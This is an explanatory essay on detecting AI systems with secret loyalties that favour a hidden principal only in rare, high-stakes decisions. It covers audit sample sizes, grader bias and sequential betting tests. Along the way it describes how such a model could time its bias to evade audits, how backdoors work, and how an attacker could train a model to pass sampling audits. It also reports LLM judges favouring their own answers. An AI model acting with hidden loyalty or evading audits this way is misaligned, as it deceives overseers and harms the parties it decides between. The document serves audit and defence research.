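# Detecting AI Bias That Appears Only in Rare, High-Stakes Decisions: What Sampling Audits Can and Cannot Show

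## What it means to be partial only when it matters

AI systems increasingly make or advise on decisions between people with opposed interests, such as two bidders for a contract or an insurer and a claimant. Such a system is partial if it favours one side for reasons unrelated to the merits. An auditor usually cannot see why the system decided as it did, but she can examine what it decided. In a sampling audit, she draws a sample of past decisions, notes which side won each, and compares the result with what she would expect of an impartial system. This works well when the system is always partial, but much less well when it is partial only in the few decisions where the stakes are high, especially if each of those decisions looks reasonable by itself.

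Much of the recent worry is about AI systems that someone has deliberately made partial. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, compared such a system to a human spy, who appears to serve an institution while working for someone else. The principal is the person or body whose interests a partial system secretly advances. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) gives a hostile state and an executive at an AI company as examples. The essay *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that the principal can also be a role, such as the US presidency.

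A secret loyalty is a disposition to advance a principal's interests that someone has intentionally instilled in an AI model and not disclosed. If the developer discloses the loyalty, for instance in the published document that describes how the model should behave, customers, critics and regulators can at least respond to it. A model might also pick up a loyalty by accident in training. The same essay suggests that something like this may have happened when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before giving an answer. An accidental loyalty is less worrying because no schemer is waiting to exploit it, but an auditor who sees only the model's decisions can't tell it from an intentional one.

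### Why one decision proves nothing

A defensible decision is one that a competent and impartial judge could also have made. Suppose two bids for a contract are close, one slightly cheaper and the other from a firm with a longer record. A system could justify picking either one equally well. If it picks the more experienced firm, and that firm happens to belong to the system's principal, the auditor learns very little about whether the system was partial.

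A single decision in the principal's favor is weak evidence of partiality, and how weak depends on how partial the system might be. Suppose an impartial system would side with the principal in half of high-stakes cases and a partial one in 80% of them. The partial system is then 1.6 times as likely as the impartial one to decide for the principal (0.8 divided by 0.5). An auditor who initially put the chance of partiality at 1% should raise it to about 1.6% after seeing one such decision, which is too low to justify withdrawing the system.

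So auditors look for patterns. The quantity they are after is the tilt: the difference between how often a system sides with the principal and how often an impartial system would, in percentage points. A system that sides with the principal in 80% of cases where an impartial one would do so in 50% has a tilt of 30 points. The average tilt is the tilt over all decisions, each counted once. (In practice nobody hands the auditor the impartial rate. If the principal's side wins 60% of its disputes, it may simply have had the better case more often.)

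A test for a tilt can flag an impartial system or miss a tilted one. Suppose an auditor tosses a coin 100 times and calls it loaded if it lands heads at least 59 times. A fair coin does that by luck in about 4.4% of such trials. This is the test's false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags an impartial system. Its power is the probability that it detects a tilt of a stated size when one is present. The power is practically 100% against a coin that lands heads 80% of the time, about 62% against a 60% coin, and about 4.5% against a 50.03% coin, which the auditor would flag hardly more often than a fair one. Requiring at least 65 heads would make false alarms very rare, but it would reduce the power against the 60% coin to below 20%. To reduce both kinds of error at once, the auditor has to toss the coin more times, and smaller tilts require more tosses.

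### A million decisions, a thousand of them large

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 decisions a year. Each decision has two sides, and the principal wants one of them to win. Both sides are always defensible, and an impartial system would pick the principal's side half the time. The decisions differ in their stakes, meaning how much the outcome matters, measured here in money. The stakes are $1,000 in 999,000 of the decisions and $10 million in the remaining 1,000.

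The system is impartial in the small decisions. In the large ones it sides with the principal 80% of the time.

| | Small decisions | Large decisions | All decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number a year | 999,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Stakes of each | $1,000 | $10 million | |
| Total stakes | $999 million | $10 billion | about $11 billion |
| Decisions for the principal | 499,500 | 800 | 500,300 |
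| Rate for the principal | 50% | 80% | 50.03% |
| Tilt | 0 points | 30 points | 0.03 points |

This is concentrated partiality, a bias that is large in a small class of consequential decisions and absent elsewhere. The bias changed the outcome of only 300 decisions in the year, on average, all in the principal's favor, and those decisions moved $3 billion.

This set-up makes the auditor's job easier than it would be in a real audit. She knows exactly what an impartial system would do, and she can use price to separate the decisions into two classes. She could treat each class as a stratum, sampling and analysing it separately. Real stakes vary over a whole range, and money may not measure them well.

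### How it differs from other tampering

Kwon and colleagues classify secret loyalties by activation breadth and action breadth. Activation breadth is the range of conditions under which the loyalty affects what the model does. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes this as ranging from one trigger that the attacker defines in advance to the model continuously assessing the context for itself. Action breadth is how far the model's actions are "pre-specified versus contextually chosen", as Dave Banerjee puts it in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026). It ranges from a model that can only insert one particular flaw into code to a model that does whatever it thinks would serve the principal.

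Concentrated partiality belongs towards the broad end of the activation dimension, even though the model is partial in only one decision out of a thousand. The model has no list of cases to act on, so it has to consider all million to pick them out. Its place on the action dimension is less clear. The model writes a new justification for each case, so its behaviour is not a fixed response. But it only ever chooses one of two acceptable options, as an impartial system would also have to do, so the act is mild in form regardless of how much money is involved.

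Bias that appears only in rare, high-stakes decisions differs from the most familiar kinds of tampering, for which auditors have better tools. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), uses the term "model subversion" for attacks that embed malicious behaviour in a model so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. It distinguishes three kinds: systematic ideological bias, basic backdoors and sophisticated secret loyalties.

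They worry least about systematic ideological bias, such as a consistent slant towards the Chinese Communist Party. The slant appears whenever the subject comes up, so evaluators can find it by repeatedly asking the model politically sensitive questions, though they admit that what counts as neutral is disputed. This tilt is present in every stratum, so a sample from any of them can reveal it.

A model with a basic backdoor has been trained to misbehave when its input contains a trigger, such as a certain phrase or, for a drone's vision system, a certain visual marker. Otherwise it behaves normally. Banerjee and Aarne rate a backdoor harder to find than a slant because it can stay inactive through an entire evaluation. But investigators can search for the trigger. Joe Kwon's *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* (2026) describes a detection method called Neural Cleanse,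 which computes the smallest change to an input that will make a model produce each possible output. If one output needs a suspiciously small change, a trigger has probably created a shortcut to it. Once investigators have a candidate trigger, they can test it on the model.

An auditor cannot confirm concentrated partiality by replaying a suspect case. Kwon argues that the "trigger" of a secret loyalty is the model's own judgment that conditions favour the principal, and that the model may act in one situation and hold back in a similar one because the risk of detection looks different. If the replay gives the same answer, the auditor only has another defensible decision. She needs results from many contexts and a way to separate favouritism from noise.

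Banerjee and Aarne define sophisticated secret loyalties as those of models that scheme for the attacker across all sorts of situations without a trigger. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this. Concentrated partiality is also a secret loyalty, but it is much simpler. The model must recognise which side the principal would prefer, notice that the sum is large, and favour that side. Lamerton and Roger (2026) have already trained simpler loyalties into models in the laboratory. In their paper, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, auditors who could only question the models and read their answers rarely found these loyalties.

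The categories can also overlap. Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented scenario in which Chinese intelligence corrupts a coding agent so that it adds subtle bugs only to American software. AI-written code that nobody has tampered with also contains bugs of this kind, and the agent adds few enough to stay within the normal range. Its loyalty depends on a trigger, but it is hidden in the same way as concentrated partiality, because each bug has an innocent explanation and there are too few of them to stand out.

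### Why save the bias for large gains

Each biased decision adds to a partial system's risk of exposure, and exposure ends its ability to help its principal. A system that is trying to help its principal as much as possible therefore has a reason not to favor the principal slightly in all million decisions.

Political scientists know this problem from espionage. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, considered double agents, cracked codes and other concealed advantages that a government can exploit only by risking their discovery, and asked when it should use them and when it should keep them for something more important. Axelrod and Iliev, in *The Timing of Cyber Conflict*, later adapted his model to secret ways into an enemy's computers. Their attacker knows today's stakes and only the odds of tomorrow's, and the best policy is a threshold: act when the stakes reach it,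 otherwise wait. The value V of the concealed advantage under a given threshold is

V = pG / [(1 − wP) + pw(P − S)]

Here p is the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in any one period, and G is the average gain when they do. S (stealth) is the probability that the advantage survives being used, and P (persistence) is the probability that it survives a period without use. The factor w discounts future gains.

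They illustrate this with a die. They set w to 0.9 and assume that an unused advantage always survives, while each use has a 50% chance of losing it. If the six faces are worth 1 to 6, the best policy under the formula is to act on a 4 or higher. If they are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, the best policy is to wait for one of the top two faces. The more the large events outweigh the ordinary ones, the longer it is worth waiting.

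In the system with a million decisions, each large decision has 10,000 times the stakes of an ordinary one. Suppose each biased act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposing the loyalty, regardless of the amount at stake. The system can expect to commit about 1,000 biased acts before somebody catches it. If it biases decisions as they come, the average stakes are about $11,000 and the principal gains about $11 million. If it biases only large decisions, the principal gains $10 billion.

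People no doubt scrutinise a $10 million decision more closely than a $1,000 one, but the extra scrutiny would have to make the bias 10,000 times as likely to be exposed before small decisions became the better place to risk it.

A more serious objection is that companies often retrain and replace AI models, and an advantage that will soon vanish anyway is worth using at once. This hardly matters if each act has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exposure. By the formula, small gains are then worth taking only if the loyalty would otherwise last no more than about 100 decisions, which this system makes in less than an hour. But a defensible decision is hard to expose. If the risk were 1 in 10 million per act, a model expected to last less than a year should take the small gains as well.

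This objection is weakened because the risk of exposure comes from the pattern of decisions, not from each act separately as in the model. A pattern is easiest to see in small decisions because there are so many of them. A 30-point tilt across all decisions would raise the overall rate from 50.03% to 80%, and a sample of 100 decisions would reveal it. Bias in small decisions would also bring only a modest reward. Siding with the principal in all 999,000 of them would gain him about $500 million, a sixth of what he gets from 300 biased acts among the large ones.

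Honest small decisions may also build trust that an agent can exploit later. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled an agent of uncertain motives who becomes trusted by being reliably useful, and identified when the agent benefits from exploiting that trust. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how to exploit a source of secret intelligence over time, note that trust-building typically comes before exploitation in the equilibria of such models. Banerjee likewise expects that a secretly loyal AI would "play nice for a long time" and act only once it had real leverage, but he bases this forecast on incentives and offers no observed case.

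The model does not have to do any of this reasoning itself. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* observes that an attacker who knows how the auditors work can keep adjusting the training until the finished model passes their tests. If those tests consist of random samples from the record, an obvious approach is to train the model to be biased only in the large decisions.

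## How many decisions it takes to detect a small average tilt

A random sample of 19,600 decisions gives an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a one-point tilt, if an impartial system would side with the principal half the time. In a sample that size, an impartial system sides with the principal 9,800 times on average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of typical variation) of 70, which is half the square root of 19,600. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the auditor flags the system only if the count is more than 1.96 standard deviations, or 137 decisions, away from 9,800 in either direction. A system with a one-point tilt sides with the principal 9,996 times on average, which is 59 decisions, or 0.84 standard deviations, above the upper limit. Its count still falls short of that limit by chance in 20% of samples, so the test detects the tilt in the other 80%, which is called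 its power.

The general formula follows from the same reasoning. The tilt has to equal 1.96 + 0.84 standard deviations of the observed rate, and a rate p measured on n decisions has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). Solving for n gives

n = (z for the false-alarm rate + z for power)² × p(1 − p) / tilt²

The z for the false-alarm rate sets how far from the fair rate the auditor puts her limits: 1.96 standard deviations for a 5% rate, 2.58 for 1%. The z for power is the margin by which a typical tilted result must clear the limit: 0.84 for 80% power, 1.28 for 90%. The term p(1 − p) measures how much a single decision varies by luck, and it is largest when p is one half. The tilt enters as a fraction, so one point is 0.01. With a 5% false-alarm rate, 80% power and p = 0.5, the formula reduces to about 1.96 / tilt². (It is a coincidence that this 1.96 looks like the z value.)

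| Tilt | Decisions to sample | Extra decisions for the principal | Standard deviation from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 785 | 39 | 14 |
| 1 point | 19,600 | 196 | 70 |
| 0.1 points | 1.96 million | 1,960 | 700 |

Detecting a tilt half as large takes four times as many decisions, because chance variation in the number of wins grows only with the square root of the sample size. Halving the tilt and quadrupling the decisions doubles both the principal's expected extra wins and the standard deviation, so the tilt is exactly as easy to distinguish from chance as before. For the system that makes a million decisions a year, detecting a tilt of 0.1 percentage points takes almost two years of decisions, and that system's average tilt is even smaller.

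The other terms matter much less. Raising the power to 90% increases the required sample by a third, and lowering the false-alarm rate to 1% increases it by half. If the fair rate is 10% instead of 50%, detecting a one-point tilt takes about 7,100 decisions. An auditor who knows which side the principal is on can test for a tilt in that direction only, which reduces the required sample by about a fifth.

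*Sample sizes required*, in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, gives a slightly more precise formula that accounts for a tilted system's results varying less than an impartial one's. The difference is negligible for small tilts, and the short formula is close even for a tilt of 15 points. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* that distinguishing a 65% rate from a 50% one with 90% power would take about 114 comparisons, and the short formula gives 117.

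All this assumes that the auditor knows the fair rate. If she doesn't, she might compare the principal's disputes with similar disputes in which he has no interest. Because both rates then vary by chance, the variance of their difference (the square of its standard deviation) is twice that of a single rate, and she needs twice as many decisions in each group. For a one-point tilt, that means 39,200 per group, or about 78,500 altogether. She also has to assume that the principal's cases were no stronger than the others.

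### Errors that a larger sample does not remove

If the auditor has the fair rate wrong, a larger sample makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose the principal's side deserves to win 50.1% of its disputes, but the auditor tests against 50%. The mistake hardly matters with 785 decisions, but with 1.96 million she will flag an impartial system 80% of the time, because the test cannot distinguish a tilt of 0.1 percentage points from an equal error in the assumed rate.

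Somebody also has to score the decisions. Sometimes the record shows which side won, but when a system writes a page of advice or awards part of a claim, a person or an AI model has to judge whom the outcome favours. The auditor may also ask graders which side deserved to win, to estimate the fair rate.

Graders' mistakes matter most when they favor one side. Suppose an impartial system decides for the principal half the time. If a grader records 6% of the principal's losses as wins and 4% of his wins as losses, the observed rate is 51%, which looks like a one-point tilt. If the two error rates are swapped, a real one-point tilt produces an observed rate of 49.9% and is hidden. With errors of 5% on both sides, an impartial system would still score 50%, and a real tilt would look a tenth smaller than it is. The auditor could make up for that by sampling about a quarter more decisions.

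Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, measured how much unequal errors can shift a result. They had an AI grader accept or reject answers to questions about videos, and compared its verdicts on 200 answers with those of two human annotators, using another model to settle the annotators' disagreements. Between runs they changed only the four worked examples in the grader's instructions. With one set of examples, made up of two acceptances and two rejections, the grader wrongly accepted 40 answers and wrongly rejected 42, and its acceptance rate was within a point of the annotators' 56.5%. With three acceptances and one rejection, it wrongly accepted 66 and wrongly rejected 7. It made fewer mistakes, 73 instead of 82, but its acceptance rate was 86%, 29.5 points too high. On a second set of questions, the rate was 19.5 points too high. The grader was a small model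 from 2024, and only one set of examples leaned towards acceptance, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

Newer models have also graded unequally, at least when grading themselves. Ansari and colleagues gave 620 questions from practising doctors to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, and had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven ranked them, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

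Their results also show how misleading a wrong fair rate can be. Claude Opus 5 preferred its own answer in 99.4% of comparisons. Against a fair rate of 50% that would be a tilt of 49 points, but the other models also tended to rank its answers first. Qwen 3.8 27B preferred its own answer in only 18.8% of comparisons, and by the same standard it would look biased against itself. Yet it still placed its answers 0.32 places higher than the others did. (Ansari and colleagues have not finished having physicians check the rankings, so it isn't known how well any of the graders judged medical quality.)

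In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in older open-weight models used as graders, which gave answers from their own model family 6.7 percentage points more support on average than graders from other families gave the same answers. An auditor whose graders had an error of that size in the principal's favour could not trust an apparent tilt of five points. By contrast, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports no significant self-preference after controlling for quality, though its graders differed considerably from one another. The auditor therefore has to measure the errors of the grader she is using. Taking a majority vote of several graders is not a substitute, because voting doesn't remove the errors they share, as *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) points out.

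If she knows the grader's error rates she can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here q₁ is the probability that the grader correctly records a win for the principal, and q₀ is the probability that it correctly records a loss. For the grader with error rates of 4% and 6%, the formula corrects the observed 51% to 50%.

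The auditor can estimate q₀ and q₁ only from decisions that both people and the AI grader have scored. The AI grader can score millions of decisions cheaply, but Lee and colleagues show that the remaining uncertainty then depends entirely on how many decisions people have scored. By their formula, if the grader is right 90% of the time on each side, detecting a one-point tilt takes about 11,000 human-scored decisions. It would take 19,600 if people scored everything and made no mistakes, so the AI grader saves less than half of the human work.

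Human graders make mistakes too. When Awuni and colleagues had two annotators compare 400 pairs of answers, the annotators agreed on only 66.5% of them. This does little harm if their mistakes are equally likely to favour either side, but if they share a lean towards the principal, the corrected estimate will contain that lean. The correction also works only if the grader makes the same errors on the audited decisions as on the human-scored ones. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that applying one shared correction to two different models can reverse the result of comparing them and make the wrong result look highly certain.

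Scoring error therefore limits how small a tilt an audit can detect. If the auditor cannot rule out a net scoring error of one point in the principal's favour, she cannot attribute an apparent one-point tilt to the system, however many decisions she samples.

### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

To use the sample-size formula, the auditor must choose a tilt to plan for without knowing the real one. If she plans for 5 points and the tilt is 30, she will score hundreds more decisions than she needs. If she instead tests the results as they come in and stops once they look significant, every extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced looks raise a 5% false-alarm rate to about 14%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that with continuous checking, a false alarm is certain eventually.

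Sequential tests let the auditor check after every decision and stop at any time without raising the false-alarm rate. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents one, designed as a betting game, that compares a model's treatment of two groups. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (Bharti, Pal and Sulam, 2026) describes a version for a single stream of results, which is simpler still when the fair rate is 50%.

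The auditor starts with an imaginary dollar. Before each decision she bets a fraction λ of her money that the principal's side will win. If it does, she gains the amount she bet, and otherwise she loses it. If she keeps λ the same throughout, her wealth is

wealth = (1 + λ)^wins × (1 − λ)^losses

Against an impartial system this is a fair game. Each bet multiplies her money by 1 + λ or 1 − λ with equal probability, so on average she ends up with the dollar she started with, however she bets. Her chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, a result called Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, she could quit on reaching $20 and make an average profit, which is impossible in a fair game. If she flags the system when she reaches $20, her false-alarm rate is at most 5% no matter how long she plays. If she doesn't know which side the principal is on, she plays a separate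 game for each side and flags the system when either reaches $40.

Her money tends to grow if the system is tilted. The best fraction to bet is twice the tilt, so against a 5-point tilt she should bet 10% of her money each time. Her money then grows by about 0.5% per decision and reaches $40 after roughly 750 decisions on average, slightly fewer than the 785 in the table. She saves many more decisions if the tilt is bigger than she expected. The same 10% bets get her to $40 in about 70 decisions if the tilt is 30 points.

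The disadvantage is that an unlucky audit can run for a long time. If she has to stop after 785 decisions, the betting test detects a 5-point tilt in only about two-thirds of audits, compared with 80% for the fixed sample.

Even with the best possible bets, detecting a small tilt takes about 1.84 / tilt² decisions on average, or 1.84 million for a tilt of 0.1 points. The auditor doesn't know the tilt, so she can't choose the best bet from the start. Chugg and colleagues adjust λ after each result and prove that the average wait is then at most on the order of (1 / tilt²) × log(1 / (tilt² × α)), where α is the false-alarm rate. Halving the tilt at least quadruples this bound.

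They tried the betting method on credit, census and health-insurance data, and compared it with a standard test repeated after every new batch of results. Without a correction for the repetition, the standard test was sometimes faster than betting, but only when its false-alarm rate was above 50%. When they halved the permitted false-alarm rate with each batch to compensate, the standard test became slower than betting. They didn't compare betting with other sequential tests, so their results show its advantage only over repeated fixed-sample tests.

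*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compares the betting test with a sequential test that Abraham Wald devised in the 1940s. Both tests tried to detect whether a service was secretly sending 30% of its requests to a different model. The betting test stopped after an average of 28 queries when the substitute was a different-sized model from the same family, and 68 when it was a distinct model. It wrongly flagged 0.45% of honest services, compared with 2.35% for Wald's test, though both had a limit of 5%. When the substitute differed only in temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, the betting test detected it within 200 queries less than 1% of the time.

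An auditor can also use betting to test several suspicions at once. With 100 possible principals, she can play a separate game for each and flag the system if any game reaches $2,000. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5% and makes the wait only about 2.5 times as long as for a single suspect. Bharti and colleagues show that she can also combine the games, averaging her winnings if she expects only a few of the suspicions to be right and multiplying them if she expects many to be.

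The auditor can even use earlier results to decide which cases to examine next. Zhou and colleagues found that such an audit could sometimes establish a weak spot in an AI system after as few as 20 cases. But an auditor who picks the cases most likely to fail cannot use them to estimate an average tilt. Zhou and colleagues also looked only for weaknesses that affected at least 5% of cases, whereas the large decisions in the running example make up only 0.1% of all decisions.

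The betting test is just as vulnerable to scoring errors as a fixed sample. If a grader's mistakes add one point to the principal's rate, the game is no longer fair, and an auditor who bets well will reach $40 against an impartial system after about 18,400 decisions on average. Chugg and colleagues partly remedy this by subtracting a tolerance from each payoff, so that the auditor's money tends to grow only if the apparent tilt is larger than the tolerance. An auditor who trusts her scoring to within one point can set the tolerance at one point. The number of decisions she needs then depends on how far the apparent tilt exceeds the tolerance. An apparent tilt of two points takes about as many decisions to detect as a one-point tilt with perfect scoring, and one of 1.1 points takes nearly two million.

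## Why a bias kept for rare decisions vanishes from the average

An auditor who tests only the overall rate will probably miss a bias that appears in one decision out of a thousand, even if she reads every decision the system makes in a year. If she tests the large decisions separately, about 22 of them are enough to detect it.

Let q be the share of decisions that are consequential and d the tilt in those decisions, and suppose there is no tilt anywhere else. The average tilt is then q × d. For the system that makes a million decisions a year, q is 0.001 and d is 0.30, so the average tilt is 0.0003, or 0.03 points. (The definition of a narrow secret loyalty in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* has the same two ingredients, a shift towards the principal and a condition that has to hold before the shift occurs.)

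Suppose the auditor draws n decisions at random and counts how many the principal won. About nq of them are consequential, so the bias adds nqd wins on average. The standard deviation from luck is √n / 2, as in any sample of n even-odds decisions. With the same false-alarm rate and power as before (5% and 80%), the extra wins have to come to 2.8 standard deviations. Setting nqd equal to 2.8 × √n / 2 and solving for n gives

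n = 1.96 / (qd)²

which is about 22 million decisions.

She could draw a random sample in the same way but analyse the consequential cases separately. The bias still adds nqd wins, but now only nq decisions contribute any luck, so the standard deviation falls to √(nq) / 2. She needs

n = 1.96 / (qd²)

or about 22,000 decisions, of which she uses about 22. And if she can tell from the record which decisions are consequential before she draws any, she can sample only those. Then q drops out altogether, and she needs 1.96 / d², or 22 decisions.

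With a tilt of 30 points in the consequential decisions, the required samples are:

| Consequential share of decisions | Testing the overall average | Random sample, consequential cases analysed separately | Sampling consequential cases only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,200 | 220 | 22 |
| 1% | 220,000 | 2,200 | 22 |
| 0.1% | 22 million | 22,000 | 22 |

If only one decision in a thousand can contain any bias, the other 999 each add random variation to the average an auditor tests. Analyzing the rare decisions separately removes that variation, but she still has to sample about a thousand decisions to get one she can use.

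The system makes only a million decisions a year, so 22 million would take 22 years. If the auditor instead reads all of one year's decisions, she avoids the risk of an unrepresentative sample, but chance still affects the year's total. An impartial system would side with the principal 500,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and the bias adds only 300 to that count. An impartial system would exceed its average by at least that much in about 27% of years. A test of the overall rate would flag the biased system about 9% of the time, compared with 5% for an impartial one.

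An auditor can easily overlook evidence that she already has. The sample of 19,600 decisions that detects a one-point average tilt would contain about 20 large decisions, in which the bias adds about six wins. The standard deviation of the number of wins is 70 across the whole sample, so six extra wins make no visible difference. For the 20 large decisions alone, it is only 2.2, so six extra wins would stand out.

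The formula is slightly inaccurate for numbers this small. An exact binomial calculation shows that 20 large decisions are enough. The auditor flags the system if the principal wins at least 15 of them, or at most 5. An impartial system has a 4.1% chance of being flagged, while one that sides with the principal 80% of the time has an 80.4% chance.

### Drawing the class in the wrong place

The 22 decisions are enough only if the auditor's class matches the one in which the system is biased. Suppose she classifies 10,000 decisions as large, and the system is biased in only 1,000 of them. The average tilt in her class is then 3 points instead of 30, and she needs about 2,200 decisions. In general, if the system is biased in a share r of her class, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 / r².

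Drawing the class too narrowly does less harm. If she looks only at the 500 largest decisions, the tilt among them is still 30 points and 22 cases are enough to detect it. So an auditor who is unsure where the bias begins should probably start with the largest decisions, as long as there are enough of them.

### Rare acts and defensible acts

The biased decisions are both rare and defensible. These are separate problems, and the effect of each is easier to see without the other.

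Suppose that every large decision contained an obvious sign of the system's loyalty, such as an instruction from the principal that the system had copied into its reasons by mistake. The auditor would have to find only one. The chance that a random decision is not large is 1 − q, so the chance that n random decisions include no large one is (1 − q)ⁿ. She wants this to be no more than 5%. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − q) has to be about −3, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, and so

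n ≈ 3 / q

Statisticians call this the rule of three. When q is 0.001, a random sample of 3,000 decisions has a 95% chance of including at least one large decision. If signs of the bias appeared only in the 300 decisions whose outcome it changed, the relevant share would be qd instead of q, and the auditor would need to sample about 10,000 decisions for the same 95% chance of finding one.

The rule also limits what she can conclude from finding nothing. If she reads 3,000 random decisions and finds no sign of bias, she can say with 95% confidence that fewer than one decision in a thousand contains such a sign. If the system makes a million decisions, almost a thousand could still contain one.

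If every decision is defensible, so that no single one reveals the bias, the auditor needs about 22 large decisions, which takes 22,000 random draws. That is only about twice the 10,000 she needed when she could recognise the biased acts. The ratio between the two sample sizes is about 0.65 / d, where d is the tilt as a fraction, so it grows from 2.2 for a tilt of 30 points to 13 for a tilt of 5 points.

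The large increase, from 22,000 to 22 million, comes from testing the overall average. A few extra wins are hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation in that average, whereas a recognisable act can be identified however many ordinary decisions surround it.

### When there are only a few large decisions

Analysing consequential decisions separately requires enough of them. If a system made only ten a year, the auditor could not have her 20 cases. Suppose she knows who the principal is and flags the system if he wins at least nine of the ten. An impartial system would be flagged with a probability of 11 in 1,024, so the false-alarm rate is 1.1%. But a system that sides with him 80% of the time would be flagged only 38% of the time. If she lowers the threshold to eight wins, she would catch the biased system 68% of the time, but the false-alarm rate would rise to 5.5%.

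With five decisions, the best she can do is flag the system only if it decides all five for the principal, which gives a false-alarm rate of 3.1% and a power of 33%. With four, an impartial system has a 1 in 16 (6.25%) chance of deciding them all for the principal, so no rule based on counting wins can keep the false-alarm rate at 5% and still flag any system, even one that always sides with the principal.

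Even weak evidence should change an auditor's estimate of whether a system is biased. If the principal wins exactly nine out of ten, the result is about 27 times as likely from a system that favours him 80% of the time as from an impartial one. An auditor who initially put the chance of partiality at 1% should raise it to about 22%. That seems high enough to justify further investigation, but not a public accusation.

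She might get more cases by waiting. Two years would give her 20 large decisions and the power she wanted, provided that the same model was still in use and had not changed its behaviour. She might also pool her results with other people's. Suppose the thousand large decisions in the running example belong to 100 organisations that use the same system, ten to each, and every organisation audits only its own. With the nine-out-of-ten rule, about 38 of them would flag the partial system, whereas only about one would flag an impartial system. No single organisation could be confident of its own result, but anyone who collected all 100 would have no doubt. (Replaying each decision many times is another way to get more observations from a few cases, though it answers a slightly different question.)

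Even with a thousand large decisions, a biased system can avoid detection by using a smaller tilt. The smallest tilt that the auditor can detect with 80% power is about 1.4 / √N, where N is the number of consequential decisions available. That is 44 percentage points for ten decisions, 14 for a hundred and 4.4 for a thousand. A 4-point tilt in the thousand large decisions would still move $400 million a year. If the auditor examined all of them, she would probably detect it, but with less than the 80% power she planned for.

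Cutting the tilt from 30 points to 10 costs the principal two-thirds of his gains, or $2 billion a year, and raises the number of large decisions the auditor needs from 22 to 196. She can easily read that many if she samples only large decisions, but if she samples from all decisions at random, she has to read 196,000 to find that many large ones.

### Fairness rules that multiply by size

Researchers who study discrimination face a closely related problem with groups of people. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a system that accepts black men and white women and rejects everyone else. If race and sex each divide the population in half, independently of each other, the system accepts half of each sex and half of each race. An auditor who checks race and sex separately will find nothing wrong, although the system never accepts a black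 woman.

They therefore proposed checking a large collection of subgroups. For each group g, let α be the group's share of the population and β the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate, ignoring the sign. A system satisfies their definition of fairness, with tolerance γ, if

α × β ≤ γ

for every group in the collection. They said explicitly that this allows an auditor to ignore a group that makes up a small enough part of the population, and that some such allowance is necessary for statistical reasons.

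The definition concerns people, but the same arithmetic applies to classes of decisions. For the large decisions, α is 0.001 and β is just under 0.30, so α × β is about 0.0003, the same as the average tilt. With a tolerance of 0.01, the system passes. It would pass even if it gave the principal every large decision, because β can't exceed 1, so the product can't exceed 0.001. Multiplying by α is reasonable if each person or decision matters equally, but the large decisions account for about 91% of the money.

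Kearns and colleagues worked out how many cases an auditor needs to estimate α × β for every group at once. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number grows with V / ε², where ε is the error the auditor will accept and V is the sum of the VC dimensions of the family of groups and the family of possible classifiers. The VC dimension measures how rich a family of rules is: it is the largest number of cases that the rules can divide in every possible way. If the groups are combinations of k yes-or-no attributes, there are 2ᵏ of them, but for a fixed system the required sample grows only in proportion to k.

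An auditor who relies on the theorem to test a product as small as 0.0003 still needs a sample as large as the overall average requires. The value of ε can be no larger than the product, so 1 / ε² is at least about 11 million. The theorem guarantees that the estimates will be accurate enough when the sample is large, but it doesn't prove that every smaller audit fails.

She does much better if she can sample directly from each class and test d itself. Suppose she has a list of 1,000 classes in which the system might be partial. Testing each at a 5% false-alarm rate would give her about 50 false alarms from an impartial system. If she divides the 5% by 1,000, the chance of any false alarm is at most 5%, and she needs about 67 cases from each class instead of 22. The whole audit takes about 67,000 cases.

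The auditor has to limit the collection of classes before she looks at the results. As they point out, anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassified. Similarly, an auditor could always define a class as "the decisions that the principal won" and find that he won all of them.

Finding the right class is harder than getting enough data. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing a large collection of groups is computationally equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts the system's decisions slightly better than chance. If a system treats some group differently, then knowing who belongs to the group helps to predict its decisions. Conversely, if a rule predicts the decisions better than chance, the system must treat the cases the rule picks out differently from the rest.

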